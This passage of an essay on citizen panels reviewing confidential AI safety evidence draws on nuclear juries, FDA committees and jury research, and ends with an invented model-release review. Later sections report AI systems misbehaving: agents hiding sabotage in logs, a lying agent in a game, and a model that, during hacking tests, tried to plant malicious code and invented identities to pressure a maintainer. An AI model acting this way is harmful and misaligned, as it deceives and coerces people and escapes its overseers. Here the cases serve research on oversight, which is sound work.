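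METR's account of that visit doesn't mention testing whether staff acted on the monitor's warnings, and Charnock and colleagues say that such findings go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring. A panel would also have to budget for costs that grow without much warning. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood planned two days on site and stayed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to cover, and their AI-assisted analysis alone cost roughly $400,000.

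Questioning staff is the easiest check for panel members to do themselves. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether today's methods for keeping models under control will still work in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready. An ordinary person can ask that and tell when somebody avoids answering. Members could also ask which tests the team stopped running, and why. Employees may be loyal or afraid, and managers may coach them, so the panel should choose whom to question and hear some of them without their managers present.

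Unannounced requests work best when the company can't tell an inspector from anyone else. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, the auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer. After receiving the answers, the auditor reveals their identity and demands proof that the company used the model it had committed to. A panel's challenger could similarly sign up as a customer and check that the filter in the virus example is on. For internal records, the challenger could name twenty files from the inventory in the morning and ask to see them by the evening.

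All of these checks fail if the company may refuse them. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the owner of the system could turn down any question. They want legislation to require companies to cooperate with important research. They point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make social media companies give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. An equivalent for AI could let a public body approve the panel's challenger and oblige companies to answer. Until such a law exists, the inventory should list the company's refusals.

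## How have lay reviewers handled contested or confidential technical evidence elsewhere?

Ordinary people have judged plans to store nuclear waste and to finish half-built reactors, and a few have sat on committees that review new drugs. All of these decisions rest on evidence about as technical as an AI company's. In the nuclear cases, most of the evidence was public, and people disagreed about whose claims to believe. The drug committees work from documents that the public may see only in part, but most of their members are scientists.

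### South Australia's waste forecast

In 2016 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, advised South Australia to consider storing other countries' nuclear waste for money. Its consultants forecast a profit of more than A$100 billion over about 120 years. The government then asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the idea. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*, 350 jurors sat for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses, including economists, safety experts, people from the industry and Aboriginal representatives.

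Two-thirds of the jurors on a South Australian citizens' jury rejected storing nuclear waste under any circumstances. The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists the concerns in their 50-page report as economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. The jurors wrote that the economic forecast rested on unsubstantiated assumptions and was too optimistic for them to give an informed answer.

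The jurors could reach that view without rebuilding the consultants' model. No country had paid another to take its spent fuel permanently on this scale, so the price in the forecast was a guess. Critics had also pointed out that two of the people behind the forecast led an association that promotes international waste stores. A second forecast by economists the jurors had chosen might have met that objection, but publishing more of the consultants' spreadsheets would not have. A panel that hears only from an evaluator the developer hired would be in much the same position.

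The vote does not show how much the forecast mattered. A juror who opposed the dump because Aboriginal communities had refused it could also have signed a paragraph about its weak economics, and a better forecast would not have changed that juror's vote.

The premier, Jay Weatherill, first responded that the debate was not over and that he had to consider all community views. He then suggested a referendum, but the opposition party came out against the plan, and he dropped it in 2017.

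### Two Korean reactors and a briefing book

South Korea's President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. By the time he took office in 2017, they were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After a public outcry, he left the choice to a citizen panel. Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, gives a detailed account based mainly on the official committee's report. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people, found 5,981 willing to take part, and drew 500 by lot so that the group matched the population in age, sex and existing opinion on the reactors. Of those, 471 voted.

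The committee wrote two chapters of the 70-page briefing book, one on the process and one on nuclear power in general. The two camps wrote one chapter each, and the committee reversed their order in half of the copies. It asked nuclear experts to check every numerical claim, but nobody reviewed the claims without numbers. To take an invented example, the experts would have checked "the plant can withstand a magnitude 7 earthquake" but not "the plant can withstand any earthquake likely to happen here".

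Both camps complained about the process. *Singori Nuclear Reactors 5 and 6's Public Consultation and the Tasks Ahead* (Hwang, 2018) gives the antinuclear side's view that 40 years of government promotion had already tilted the debate and that people living near the reactors had too little voice. An antinuclear campaigner who monitored the process also thought the government should have checked the facts itself, because the industry knew more and had more power. Critics on the other side said Moon had pushed members towards a "no" by halting construction before they met.

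Members had about a month to study, with 11 video lectures and experts from each side on call, before meeting for three days. They discussed each topic in groups of nine or ten for an hour, and each group then put one question to each side. The side being asked had two minutes to answer, the other had two minutes to rebut, and the first had one minute to reply. Many members said an hour was too short, partly because they spent much of it deciding which questions to ask. A panel on AI could avoid this by letting each member submit questions in writing the night before.

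In the final survey 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, yet 53.2% also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. These views are compatible, since someone who dislikes nuclear power may still not want to abandon two reactors that are a third built. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) report in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* that the number of undecided members fell from about 130 before the three days to about 13 afterwards. All three work at a graduate school run by the nuclear industry, but they used the committee's own survey data.

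Moon accepted the verdict and resumed construction. His wider plan to phase out nuclear power did not last. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea's 'unstable' nuclear energy policy* (2023) explains that his party never wrote it into law and the next government reversed it. A group of local residents that came out of the panel has lasted longer. According to Asia Business Daily, it began observing the construction in 2018 and had 50 members by its fifth year. A standing group like this could check whether a company keeps its promises, which a panel that meets once cannot do, but in Korea the reactors' operator runs the group.

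Two later Korean panels dealt with spent nuclear fuel. Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"* reports that in one, members' correct answers to questions about energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, so nearly a third were still wrong. In the other, in 2020, 81.4% of 145 residents of the city of Gyeongju voted for a larger waste store. Critics alleged that people linked to the plant's operator had got onto the panel, and the organisers replied that their checks would have exposed them (Asia Business Daily, *Review Committee*). An AI panel could face the same accusation, so its organisers should publish their screening methods in advance.

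### Partly secret papers at the Food and Drug Administration

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. Before a meeting, the company and the agency's own reviewers each write a briefing paper. The agency posts both online, usually two working days ahead, after removing trade secrets and other confidential business information. It can also close part of a meeting to the public while members discuss confidential material, such as how the company makes the drug.

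The pair of papers is the most useful part of this design. The agency's reviewers usually have the data on individual patients and can redo the company's analysis, so members can compare the company's account of a trial with one from people who have the same data and do not profit from approval. A panel on frontier AI would get something similar if its challenger replied in writing to the company's safety case and members received both documents together.

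Many FDA advisory committees reserve a seat for a consumer representative, sometimes without a vote. The agency looks for people with links to consumer groups who can also analyse scientific data, so these representatives are not random citizens. Public interest groups told the agency that many consumer seats are empty or go to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*. A 2026 Federal Register notice about one committee makes consumer representatives optional and nonvoting. Members must declare their financial interests and stay out of meetings that could affect those interests, but GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, calls for more openness about how the agency rules on conflicts of interest.

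The FDA's advisory committees met much less often in 2025 than in earlier years, as Gingery (2025) reported in *US FDA Sees Advisory Committee Volume Collapse In 2025*. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* counted 33 committees at the start of that year, and GAO still found more than 30 in March 2026. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the agency's drug centre, said it "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes him as calling the meetings redundant and a great deal of work for companies and the agency.

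Several companies asked the FDA for a public advisory meeting, and at least three said the agency had told them to prepare for one and then changed its mind, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*.

The agency also overruled its committees in three of seven decisions in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved a drug that one committee had voted against and rejected another that a committee had supported. Seven decisions are too few to establish a trend. The agency now relies more on hand-picked "expert panels". *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises the argument of two legal and medical scholars that these panels may break the federal law on advisory committees.

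Officials could stop calling meetings, which weakened the committees without abolishing them. A law that creates a panel on frontier AI should therefore specify which events require it to meet, such as the release of a model above a stated capability threshold.

### The People's Panel on AI

The closest precedent on AI is British. In November 2023 the UK government hosted a summit on frontier AI safety, and civil society groups, companies and universities held a week of public events around it called the AI Fringe. Connected by Data, a campaign group, set up a citizen panel to follow both. The group's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a plan for the Sortition Foundation to choose 12 members at random; 11 took part.

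Members of the People's Panel on AI saw only public information. Over four days they went to Fringe talks, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched recordings of the summit's closing session. The organisers put the project together in six weeks. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that members could offer informed views after about six hours of discussion. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the organisers, who wanted the experiment to succeed.

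*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the panel's seven recommendations, which include a global governing body with citizens on it and a British system in which experts supply the evidence and citizens take part in the decisions. Members argued that the public already trusts citizens with serious decisions on juries. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) reports the panel's red lines, one of which was that AI should not replace judges or jurors.

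Members recommended a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. It would protect companies' intellectual property, but companies would have to open it when something went wrong. The AI Fringe report on the week describes it as a tamper-proof record of private activity that investigators could read when the public interest required it. The members did not ask to read the records themselves. The idea is similar to the append-only test log and trusted intermediary that AI researchers have proposed.

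The panel members also listed what they had wanted to hear more about, including who holds power over the technology and what practical systems would stop AI from becoming a weapon of mass destruction. A company's unpublished safeguards reports would have been the best source on the second point. But the panel never had to decide about a particular model, so its work is weak evidence of how well citizens would judge a system card or a safety case.

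### How well jurors follow experts

Researchers have studied comprehension much more closely in juries than in citizen panels. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided criminal cases that juries were hearing. *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 trials, and judge and jury agreed in about 78% of them. They did not disagree more often when the evidence was difficult, which suggests that hard evidence did not confuse the jurors. The study is old, though, and judge and jury could both have been wrong when they agreed.

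In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a man ill, varying the expert's qualifications and how technical his language was. Jurors went mostly by what the expert said when his language was plain, and his qualifications made little difference, but when it was highly technical, the better-qualified expert persuaded them more. A citizen panel that receives a safety case in its original technical language may likewise rely on the experts' qualifications.

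Lay reviewers can also misread accurate statistics. In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) told 144 students about a suspect whose hair matched the criminal's. Some read that an innocent person had a 2% chance of matching, and 22% of them wrongly concluded that the suspect was 98% likely to be guilty. Others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 4% of them made the same mistake. In a second experiment, most participants missed the error in at least one of two flawed arguments about such figures. A company's lawyer could therefore mislead a panel using only accurate numbers.

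Several aids have had some success:

| Aid | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written summaries of expert testimony | ForsterLee, Horowitz and colleagues (2000), mock jurors in a chemical injury case | Jurors with the summaries were better at telling strong claims from weak ones |
| Questions from jurors | Heuer and Penrod (1994), 160 real trials in 33 American states, with the aids assigned at random | Jurors felt better informed; the questions seldom uncovered important new facts |
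| Notebooks, checklists, notes and questions | Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011), 480 people from a Delaware jury pool in 60 mock juries hearing DNA evidence | Modest gains in understanding |

Questions seem to help members follow evidence more than they help them expose a company that is hiding something. Exposing it is the challenger's job, but a challenger may not make members better at spotting bad evidence. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which one expert's research was either sound or flawed. An opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at recognising the flawed research, even when the opposing expert explained what was wrong with it. A challenger who attacks everything could therefore leave a panel doubting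 a company's good tests as much as its bad ones. It might help if the challenger also had to state which tests are sound.

Most of these studies lasted hours and used jurors who could not study the subject, whereas a citizen panel may have several weekends. They also used open evidence. The Incedal jurors heard secret evidence, but English law forbids them to describe their deliberations, so researchers cannot learn from them whether secrecy changed how they weighed it.

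### Why should anyone else accept the verdict?

Even a panel that understood everything would have to persuade millions of people who were not in the room. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a citizen panel with the power to decide would ask everybody else to defer to it blindly. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, people should be able to see the rules they live under as ones they could reasonably accept, which means that others owe them reasons and a chance to answer back.
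2. A panel's appeal is that its members resemble the public. But they study and deliberate, and often change their minds, so by the end they no longer think as the public does.
3. Members usually disagree when they vote. An outsider who shares some members' values cannot tell whether those members ended up in the majority.
4. Outsiders therefore have no particular reason to think they would have reached the majority's conclusion, and they can't vote the members out if they object.

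Lafont thinks citizen panels should be used to challenge official decisions, warn of neglected problems and start public debate, and that the public should remain free to reject their recommendations.

Defenders reply that every large democracy depends on deference. Few voters read the bills their representatives pass, and almost none see the classified briefings. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore defends assemblies chosen by lot, and she would also keep them open to the wider public through transparency, outside submissions and referendums. Lafont's supporters can answer that voters at least choose their representatives, often know their views and can remove them.

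In a 2015 paper, Mark Warren and John Gastil argue that busy people often reasonably rely on others for information, and that a panel can be a good source because its members have no career or party to protect. Oregon has used panels this way, with about two dozen voters studying a ballot measure and writing a page of findings and arguments, which the state mailed to every voting household. Voters could read the panel's reasons and still ignore its opinion.

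Surveys suggest that trust in panels depends heavily on what they decide. Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in 15 Western European countries and found the most support for assemblies among those who distrusted elites or felt less politically competent. Support was also higher among people who expected an outcome they liked. In a Belgian experiment with 3,102 people, van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) found that, compared with a decision by politicians alone, political support was higher when the government adopted a citizen panel's recommendations in full and lower when it ignored them. A government that sets up an AI panel for show could therefore end up less trusted than before.

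Secrecy does not necessarily destroy trust. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014) asked Swedes about hypothetical school decisions and found that people accepted decisions made behind closed doors more readily when the decision-makers carefully justified them afterwards. Full openness usually added little. But the participants could understand and judge the justification, whereas a panel on frontier AI might have to leave out the fact that determined its decision.

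That is why Lafont's objection gets stronger as more of the file is secret.

| Evidence that decided the vote | What an outsider can do | Whom an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public file | Read it and argue with the panel's reasons | Nobody in particular |
| Confidential panel file or supervised reading | Read the public reasons and learn that there were others | The members |
| Material that only an intermediary has read | Ask who the intermediary is and who pays them | The members and the intermediary |

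In the first row, anyone who doubts the Korean panel's verdict can read the same briefing book, so deferring to the panel isn't blind. In the lower rows, members can answer any criticism with "you would agree if you had seen what we saw". That may be true, but no outsider can test it. Landemore's referendum doesn't help much, because the voters could not see the evidence. Her proposal with Audrey Tang for a worldwide assembly to reassure rival governments is the most exposed to this objection, because the assembly's whole purpose is to reassure people who can't check for themselves.

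The objection that the public must defer blindly applies more strongly to the realistic alternative, in which a company or an agency decides alone on the same secret evidence. The public then defers just as blindly, but to people with more at stake in the outcome. The objection is still a reason not to treat the panel's verdict as the considered view of the public. It also favours giving the panel the roles Lafont accepts, such as demanding that a company publish more or sending a decision back to elected politicians.

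A panel could also vote twice, first on the public file and again after seeing the confidential evidence, to show the public how much it is asking them to take on trust. If 30 of 40 members vote to approve a model the first time and 29 the second, outsiders can judge most of the case for themselves. If the second vote falls to 14, they learn that something they can't see changed at least 16 members' minds, and they can press for as much of it as is safe to release. The first vote should be secret, because some members might otherwise be reluctant to change their position.

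## Which decisions call for direct inspection, and what would the panel see for each?

When a panel's vote depends on secret evidence, outsiders have to take part of the verdict on trust, so the panel should read secret material only where it would improve the decision. In *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (August 2026), the blogger Xiyue argued that citizens' assemblies can decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue argued that they should not diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge.

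This division would avoid much of the secrecy problem because most of the dangerous detail belongs to diagnosis. A panel that kept to Xiyue's other tasks could do much of its work from the public file. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, makes the same point in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, saying that experts can tell us what is possible but the public has to say what is desirable.

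However, Xiyue does not explain how an assembly could judge an institution's conduct without learning what happened. The post also leaves out the decision that matters most to companies, whether they may release a particular model. That decision depends on both facts and values.

### Whoever picks the facts can steer the answer

A panel that doesn't see the evidence itself has to rely on someone else's account of it. Suppose members rule that a model must not give novices "significant help" in making a virus. In a trial, two of 40 novices succeed without the model and four of 40 succeed with it. If experts decide whether that difference is significant, they also decide how much risk the public will bear, even though the citizens wrote the rule.

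The scientist Arthur Kantrowitz's older proposal for a "science court" ran into the same difficulty. He wanted scientists to settle disputed facts first and leave questions of value for later. According to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), farmers rejected one such court as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk rejects separating facts from values, arguing that people can't usefully debate the science apart from the policy it will serve. In her version, scientists on opposing sides question each other before a jury of randomly selected citizens, who then choose between two policies.

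Pamuk's example is the early American advice on masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Health officials all said that masks did not help, while scientists were still debating the evidence. She thinks this made people less willing to believe the opposite advice when it came in April 2020. *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises doubts about her court because jurors would arrive with preconceptions and legislators could ignore the jurors.

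The most detailed evidence on steering comes from Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a permanent citizens' body has worked with the regional parliament since 2019. A council of 24 former assembly members chooses the topics, experts and facilitators. But Junius (2025) reports in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* that civil servants draw up a list of experts, and the council has always adopted it. The council meets once a month, and one member admitted that it would struggle to find out if the civil servants manipulated the selection.

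Junius interviewed 17 people about how vulnerable the system was to capture, but did not set out to establish whether anyone had captured it. In one reassuring case from the interviews, participants and outside academics complained that a facilitator was steering the discussion too much, and the organisers replaced him.

Writers on citizens' assemblies have raised similar worries. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* describes concerns that the chairs of Irish assemblies shape the outcome by choosing the experts. Pfeffer, in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, notes that the people who set an agenda can favour some solutions just by how they frame the issue. Standpoint (2019) calls the assembly a way for part of the elite to skew the debate.

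Organisers have standard safeguards against slanted briefings. Involve's *Myth*, a short defence of assemblies, describes how a balanced advisory group designs the information, members can ask for more, and organisers put the evidence online in full. But organisers can't publish secret evidence, so outsiders can't check whether a briefing based on it is slanted. Even a panel that sees no secrets may depend on experts with a stake in the outcome. Under Frazier's plan for a council on AI constitutions, experts from government and industry would compile the training material.

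The risk of steering is a good reason to let panel members see some originals and call some of their own witnesses. DemocracyNext's guide for organisers recommends that members question speakers, including experts and advocates they have chosen themselves. Members can still leave the diagnosis of an incident to specialists, but they need enough of the facts to notice when a specialist's answer has settled a question of values.

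### A test for when to look

Whether members should read the originals depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the summary misleads them on a point that would change the decision
- q, the chance that lay readers would notice
- H, the harm they would avoid by noticing
- C, the cost of inspection through leaks and delay

Inspection is worth it when p × q × H is greater than C.

Suppose the summary has a 5% chance of misleading the panel, lay readers would notice 40% of the time, and noticing would avoid 1,000 units of harm. Inspection is then worth 0.05 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 20 units. If it costs 15 units, members should read the originals. If the file consists of computer code and members would notice a problem only 5% of the time, inspection is worth 2.5 units, and they should rely on an intermediary. With the other figures unchanged, the balance tips when members have a 30% chance of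 noticing. (These numbers are all invented, as are the others in this part of the section.)

The relevant p is the chance that an error has survived earlier checks. If a challenger and an evaluator have already read the originals and cut that chance from 5% to 1%, the panel's inspection is worth only 4 units.

Organisers can also reduce the expected harm from leaks. Suppose each reader has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a document, and a leak would do 1,000 units of harm. If all 40 members read it, the chance of a leak is about 4% and the expected harm is 39 units, almost twice what inspection is worth. If five members drawn by lot read it and report to the others, the expected harm falls to 5 units. Five readers will probably notice less than 40 would, but even if q fell to 20%, inspection would still be worth 10 units. Blacking out the dangerous lines would reduce the expected harm further.

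Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and a company has a reason to exaggerate the harm from leaks, so the organisers should make the estimates after hearing from the company and the challenger. When both the harm avoided and the harm from a leak could run to thousands of deaths, small errors in the estimates can reverse the answer. It is then better to separate the dangerous passages from the rest than to argue about the estimates.

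The calculation leaves out deterrence. People who know that citizens may open the original files will probably write more careful summaries, so a panel should occasionally inspect a file even when the calculation comes out slightly against inspecting it. The calculation also leaves out the risk that lay readers may see wrongdoing where there is none, so an expert should check any alarm before it affects anybody's vote.

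### What lay readers notice

The value of q varies widely with the material. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited 424 people online for tasks that included judging from transcripts whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. Three to five people judged each transcript. About two-thirds of the transcripts involved deception or sabotage, so a reader who called every transcript suspicious would have been right about that often.

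| Transcripts | Majority of lay readers right | Right if a reader always said "suspicious" | GPT-5-mini, an AI model, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in which an AI tutor may be pushing the user towards an unsafe act, such as clicking a strange link | 83% | About 64% | 82% |
| Chats in which an AI may be arguing for a false answer | 73% | About 67% | 82% |
| Logs of an AI agent doing office work, perhaps with a secret harmful task | 42% | About 67% | 58% |

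Lay readers did well on the tutoring chats, only slightly better on the false answers than if they had suspected every one, and badly on the agents' logs. The last result may slightly understate their ability, because Xu and colleagues classed a log as innocent if the agent did not complete its secret task, so readers who objected to a failed attempt would have been marked wrong. The readers came from a pool that had already qualified for AI-related work, so a panel drawn by lot might do worse at first, although it would have more time and could discuss what it read.

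People caught manipulation and warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Xu and colleagues had removed the models' written reasoning because it made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect. A panel should ask for that reasoning, though it reveals less in some models than in others, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

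Panel members should write down their own view before they hear anyone else's. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions that were hardest for it. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not significantly improve it where the AI was wrong. A confident evaluator might have the same effect on a panel.

Interviewing a model is a poor substitute for reading its records. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player questions two AI agents, one of which may lie, and then shuts one down. Players of the Italian version picked the liar in 56.6% of 415 games, barely better than chance. A simple rule based on features of the liar's answers, such as being shorter, vaguer and less helpful, was right 75.6% of the time. The players had nothing to check the answers against,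 but panel members could compare what a model said with records of what it did.

An incident in July 2026 shows how the work might divide. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing models on hacking exercises when some of them acted against real targets. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused.

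Anyone can judge whether inventing people to pressure a volunteer is acceptable, but confirming that the code was malicious takes a programmer. How far the model recognised that it was acting against real people is a question for specialists. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, quotes the institute as uncertain about this. The institute later replayed the scenario to investigate.

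Most kinds of evidence raise both sorts of question:

| Material | What members can judge | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| A chat about a virus | Whether the model refused and then helped anyway | Whether the help would have worked |
| An agent's log | Whether it lied, hid its actions or ignored an instruction | What its code did |
| Messages between staff | Whether managers knew of a problem and kept quiet | How serious the problem was technically |
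| A summary and the report behind it | Whether the summary leaves out bad news | Whether the test was any good |

A biological protocol is the extreme case of material unsuited to direct inspection, because panel members would learn almost nothing from reading it and a leak could be disastrous.

### Six decisions

The table applies the test to six decisions, using the four disclosure tiers. The examples are illustrative because no panel has yet made any of these decisions with access to secret evidence.

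| Decision | What the panel sees | Who may vouch for the rest | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an acceptable risk level | The public file | Experts from opposing sides, in public | The briefing frames the question, or the level is too vague to apply |
| Approving a release | The confidential panel file, plus supervised reading of transcripts drawn by lot; code and biology stay with an intermediary | An evaluator answerable to someone other than the developer, with a challenger checking | A damaging test is missing from the inventory |
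| Ruling on a disputed redaction | Supervised reading of the passage if it is a trade secret or concerns security; intermediary only if it could help someone cause harm | An outsider who has read the whole document | Members accept the label "dangerous" because they can't test it |
| Settling a disagreement between developer and evaluator | Both written arguments in the confidential panel file; supervised reading if they disagree about conduct | A second evaluator who works separately | The better speaker wins |
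| Reviewing conduct after an incident | Supervised reading of messages, logs and a timeline, most of which move to the public file after repairs | Somebody who had no part in the incident | Records are missing, or hindsight makes every mistake look obvious |
| Acting in an emergency | Nothing at the time (intermediary only); members set limits beforehand from the public file and review the action afterwards | The official in charge, who must justify the action later | Officials stretch the word "emergency" |

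At present, companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Austin cites an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the benefits of AI justify some harm. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 0% on asking the public what risks it would accept, because it found no evidence that the developer had ever done so.

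A panel should set the level a model must meet before the model exists. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that conventional risk management sets its criteria at the planning stage and compares the results with them later. If the panel waits for the results, people will be tempted to choose a level that the model happens to meet. The level should also be specific enough for a stranger to apply. For example, the panel could require that a trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success find no such increase. Applying that test is mostly arithmetic, whereas a standard of "no significant help to novices" would leave experts to decide what counts as significant.

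When members dispute a redaction, they are the best judges of whether the passage would change their minds, but they can't judge whether it would help somebody make a virus. If the company says only that the passage contains a trade secret, members can read it themselves under a duty of confidentiality and say whether it matters. If the company says the passage is dangerous, an outside specialist should read it and answer the members' written questions. Members should also ask whether removing only a few words would be enough.

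Pamuk's court suits disagreements between a developer and an evaluator, because each side would have to answer the other in front of the people deciding. The organisers should first establish whether the two sides disagree about the failure rate or only about whether it is tolerable. A second evaluator can rerun the test if the reported rates differ. Further measurement won't settle a disagreement about what is tolerable, so the panel should decide that.

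After an incident, whoever usually vouches for the evidence may be the one whose conduct is in question. Willison was most surprised that Britain's AI Security Institute had run the agents without isolating them from the network. A panel reviewing that incident would have to examine the institute's own precautions, so it could not rely on the institute alone, even if its report were frank. Members could judge much of this from messages and timelines, which might show whether anyone had warned that the agents could reach the internet and who had decided to go ahead.

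There may also be far more evidence than any panel could read. In four incidents, Anthropic's models reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. At a minute per transcript, 40 people reading eight hours a day would need about 16 months. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That result is some evidence that the review works, because a review that missed half of all such cases would have had only a 6% chance of finding all four. A review that missed a fifth would still have had a 41% chance, so the panel should ask an outsider to plant a few dozen realistic cases and count how many Claude finds. Members can easily understand that check, even though they could never repeat the review.

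In an emergency, even a small panel would be too slow. On 28 July, AISI, the British institute, received a security alert about data leaving one of its systems. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, then declared a security incident and stopped all related tests. Calling 40 citizens together would have taken days. A panel could instead decide in advance what kind of evidence would allow officials to suspend a model for up to, say, 14 days. To stop officials from defining "emergency" too broadly, the suspension could end automatically unless the panel has reviewed it by then.

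### One release, from filing to published reasons

Releases are the hardest of the six decisions to organise, because they use all four tiers. Everything in the following example is invented.

A law gives a panel of 40 citizens the final say on whether a company can sell its new model for public chat. The panel's organisers, not the company, appoint and pay a challenger and an evaluator.

The company files its safety case on day 1, with an inventory of 212 items. Members may read 206 of them, including 17 that are available only in the supervised reading room. The other six include the full laboratory protocol from a trial with novices. The challenger compares the inventory with the company's records of chip use and finds an unlisted test that the company started in January and abandoned. The company adds it as item 213 and explains that the software crashed. The challenger reads the partial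 results and tells the members that they support this explanation.

The members meet on day 8. They study the public file and take a secret vote, in which 33 of the 40 would approve the release. Then they receive the confidential panel file, which contains a 30-page version of the safety case and the challenger's written reply. The safety case's argument is intact, and only the names of three laboratory steps are blacked out.

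The challenger disputes the company's claim that its model refused 2,000 of 2,030 dangerous requests, or 98.5%. A program counted the refusals, and the challenger doubts that it counted them correctly, but the company stands by the number. Members can easily tell whether a model refused, and the organisers can black out the dangerous lines, so this claim passes the inspection test. The company and the evaluator also disagree about whether the 30 admitted failures would have helped a novice. Members couldn't judge that by reading them, so two virologists examine the failures separately.

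The company published a hash of each of the 2,000 transcripts when it filed, so it can't alter them now without detection. The challenger sets aside the 60 conversations about the most dangerous requests and reads them all with one of the virologists, who finds only genuine refusals. The members draw 120 of the other 1,940 by lot in a public session, and a technician checks each transcript against its hash.

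The supervised reading takes an afternoon, and members leave their phones outside. Each member reads nine transcripts. Three people read each transcript without conferring and judge whether the model went on to help after it refused. They flag five transcripts. The challenger's staff check the full text and find three false alarms, where the model only explained why the request was dangerous. In the other two, the model apologises and then answers the question.

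The panel agreed beforehand that any confirmed error would lead to a larger sample at the company's expense. The challenger's staff read another 300 transcripts and find four more errors. That makes six errors in 420 transcripts, a rate that would give about 28 among the 1,940. The company then traces the errors to its program, which counted every reply that began with an apology as a refusal. It recounts all the transcripts and finds 31 errors. The refusal rate falls only from 98.5% to 97%, but the number of failures more than doubles, from 30 to 61.

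Next, the members ask the evaluator the questions they sent in the night before. They ask which facts came only from the company, and the evaluator admits to reading the 30 failures but not checking the 2,000 refusals. They ask what result would have changed the evaluator's conclusion, and the evaluator says a failure rate above 5%. The corrected rate is 3%, so the evaluator still recommends approval. The scientist who ran the trial with novices also answers questions and concedes that 80 people were too few to rule out a modest effect.

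Before the vote, the company receives the panel's provisional findings in writing and has five days to reply. It accepts the new count but argues that none of the 31 answers would have helped anybody, and that its separate filter, which was off during the test, would have blocked them. The virologists agree that 29 of the answers would not have helped, but they find useful advice in the other two. The challenger submits the two requests that produced those answers to the version intended for sale, with the filter on, and the filter blocks both answers.

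On day 42 the panel votes 27 to 13 to approve the release with conditions. The filter must stay on for every customer, and the challenger may check this at any time by signing up as one. The approval lapses after six months, or immediately if anyone finds a test the company left out of the inventory.

The outcome in this example depends on the voting rule. Approving a release takes two-thirds of the members, so 27 votes out of 40 are just enough. Ostbelgien's assemblies need consensus or four-fifths of the votes to adopt a recommendation, and under that rule the company would have lost. Whoever creates a panel should therefore set the threshold long before a company files.

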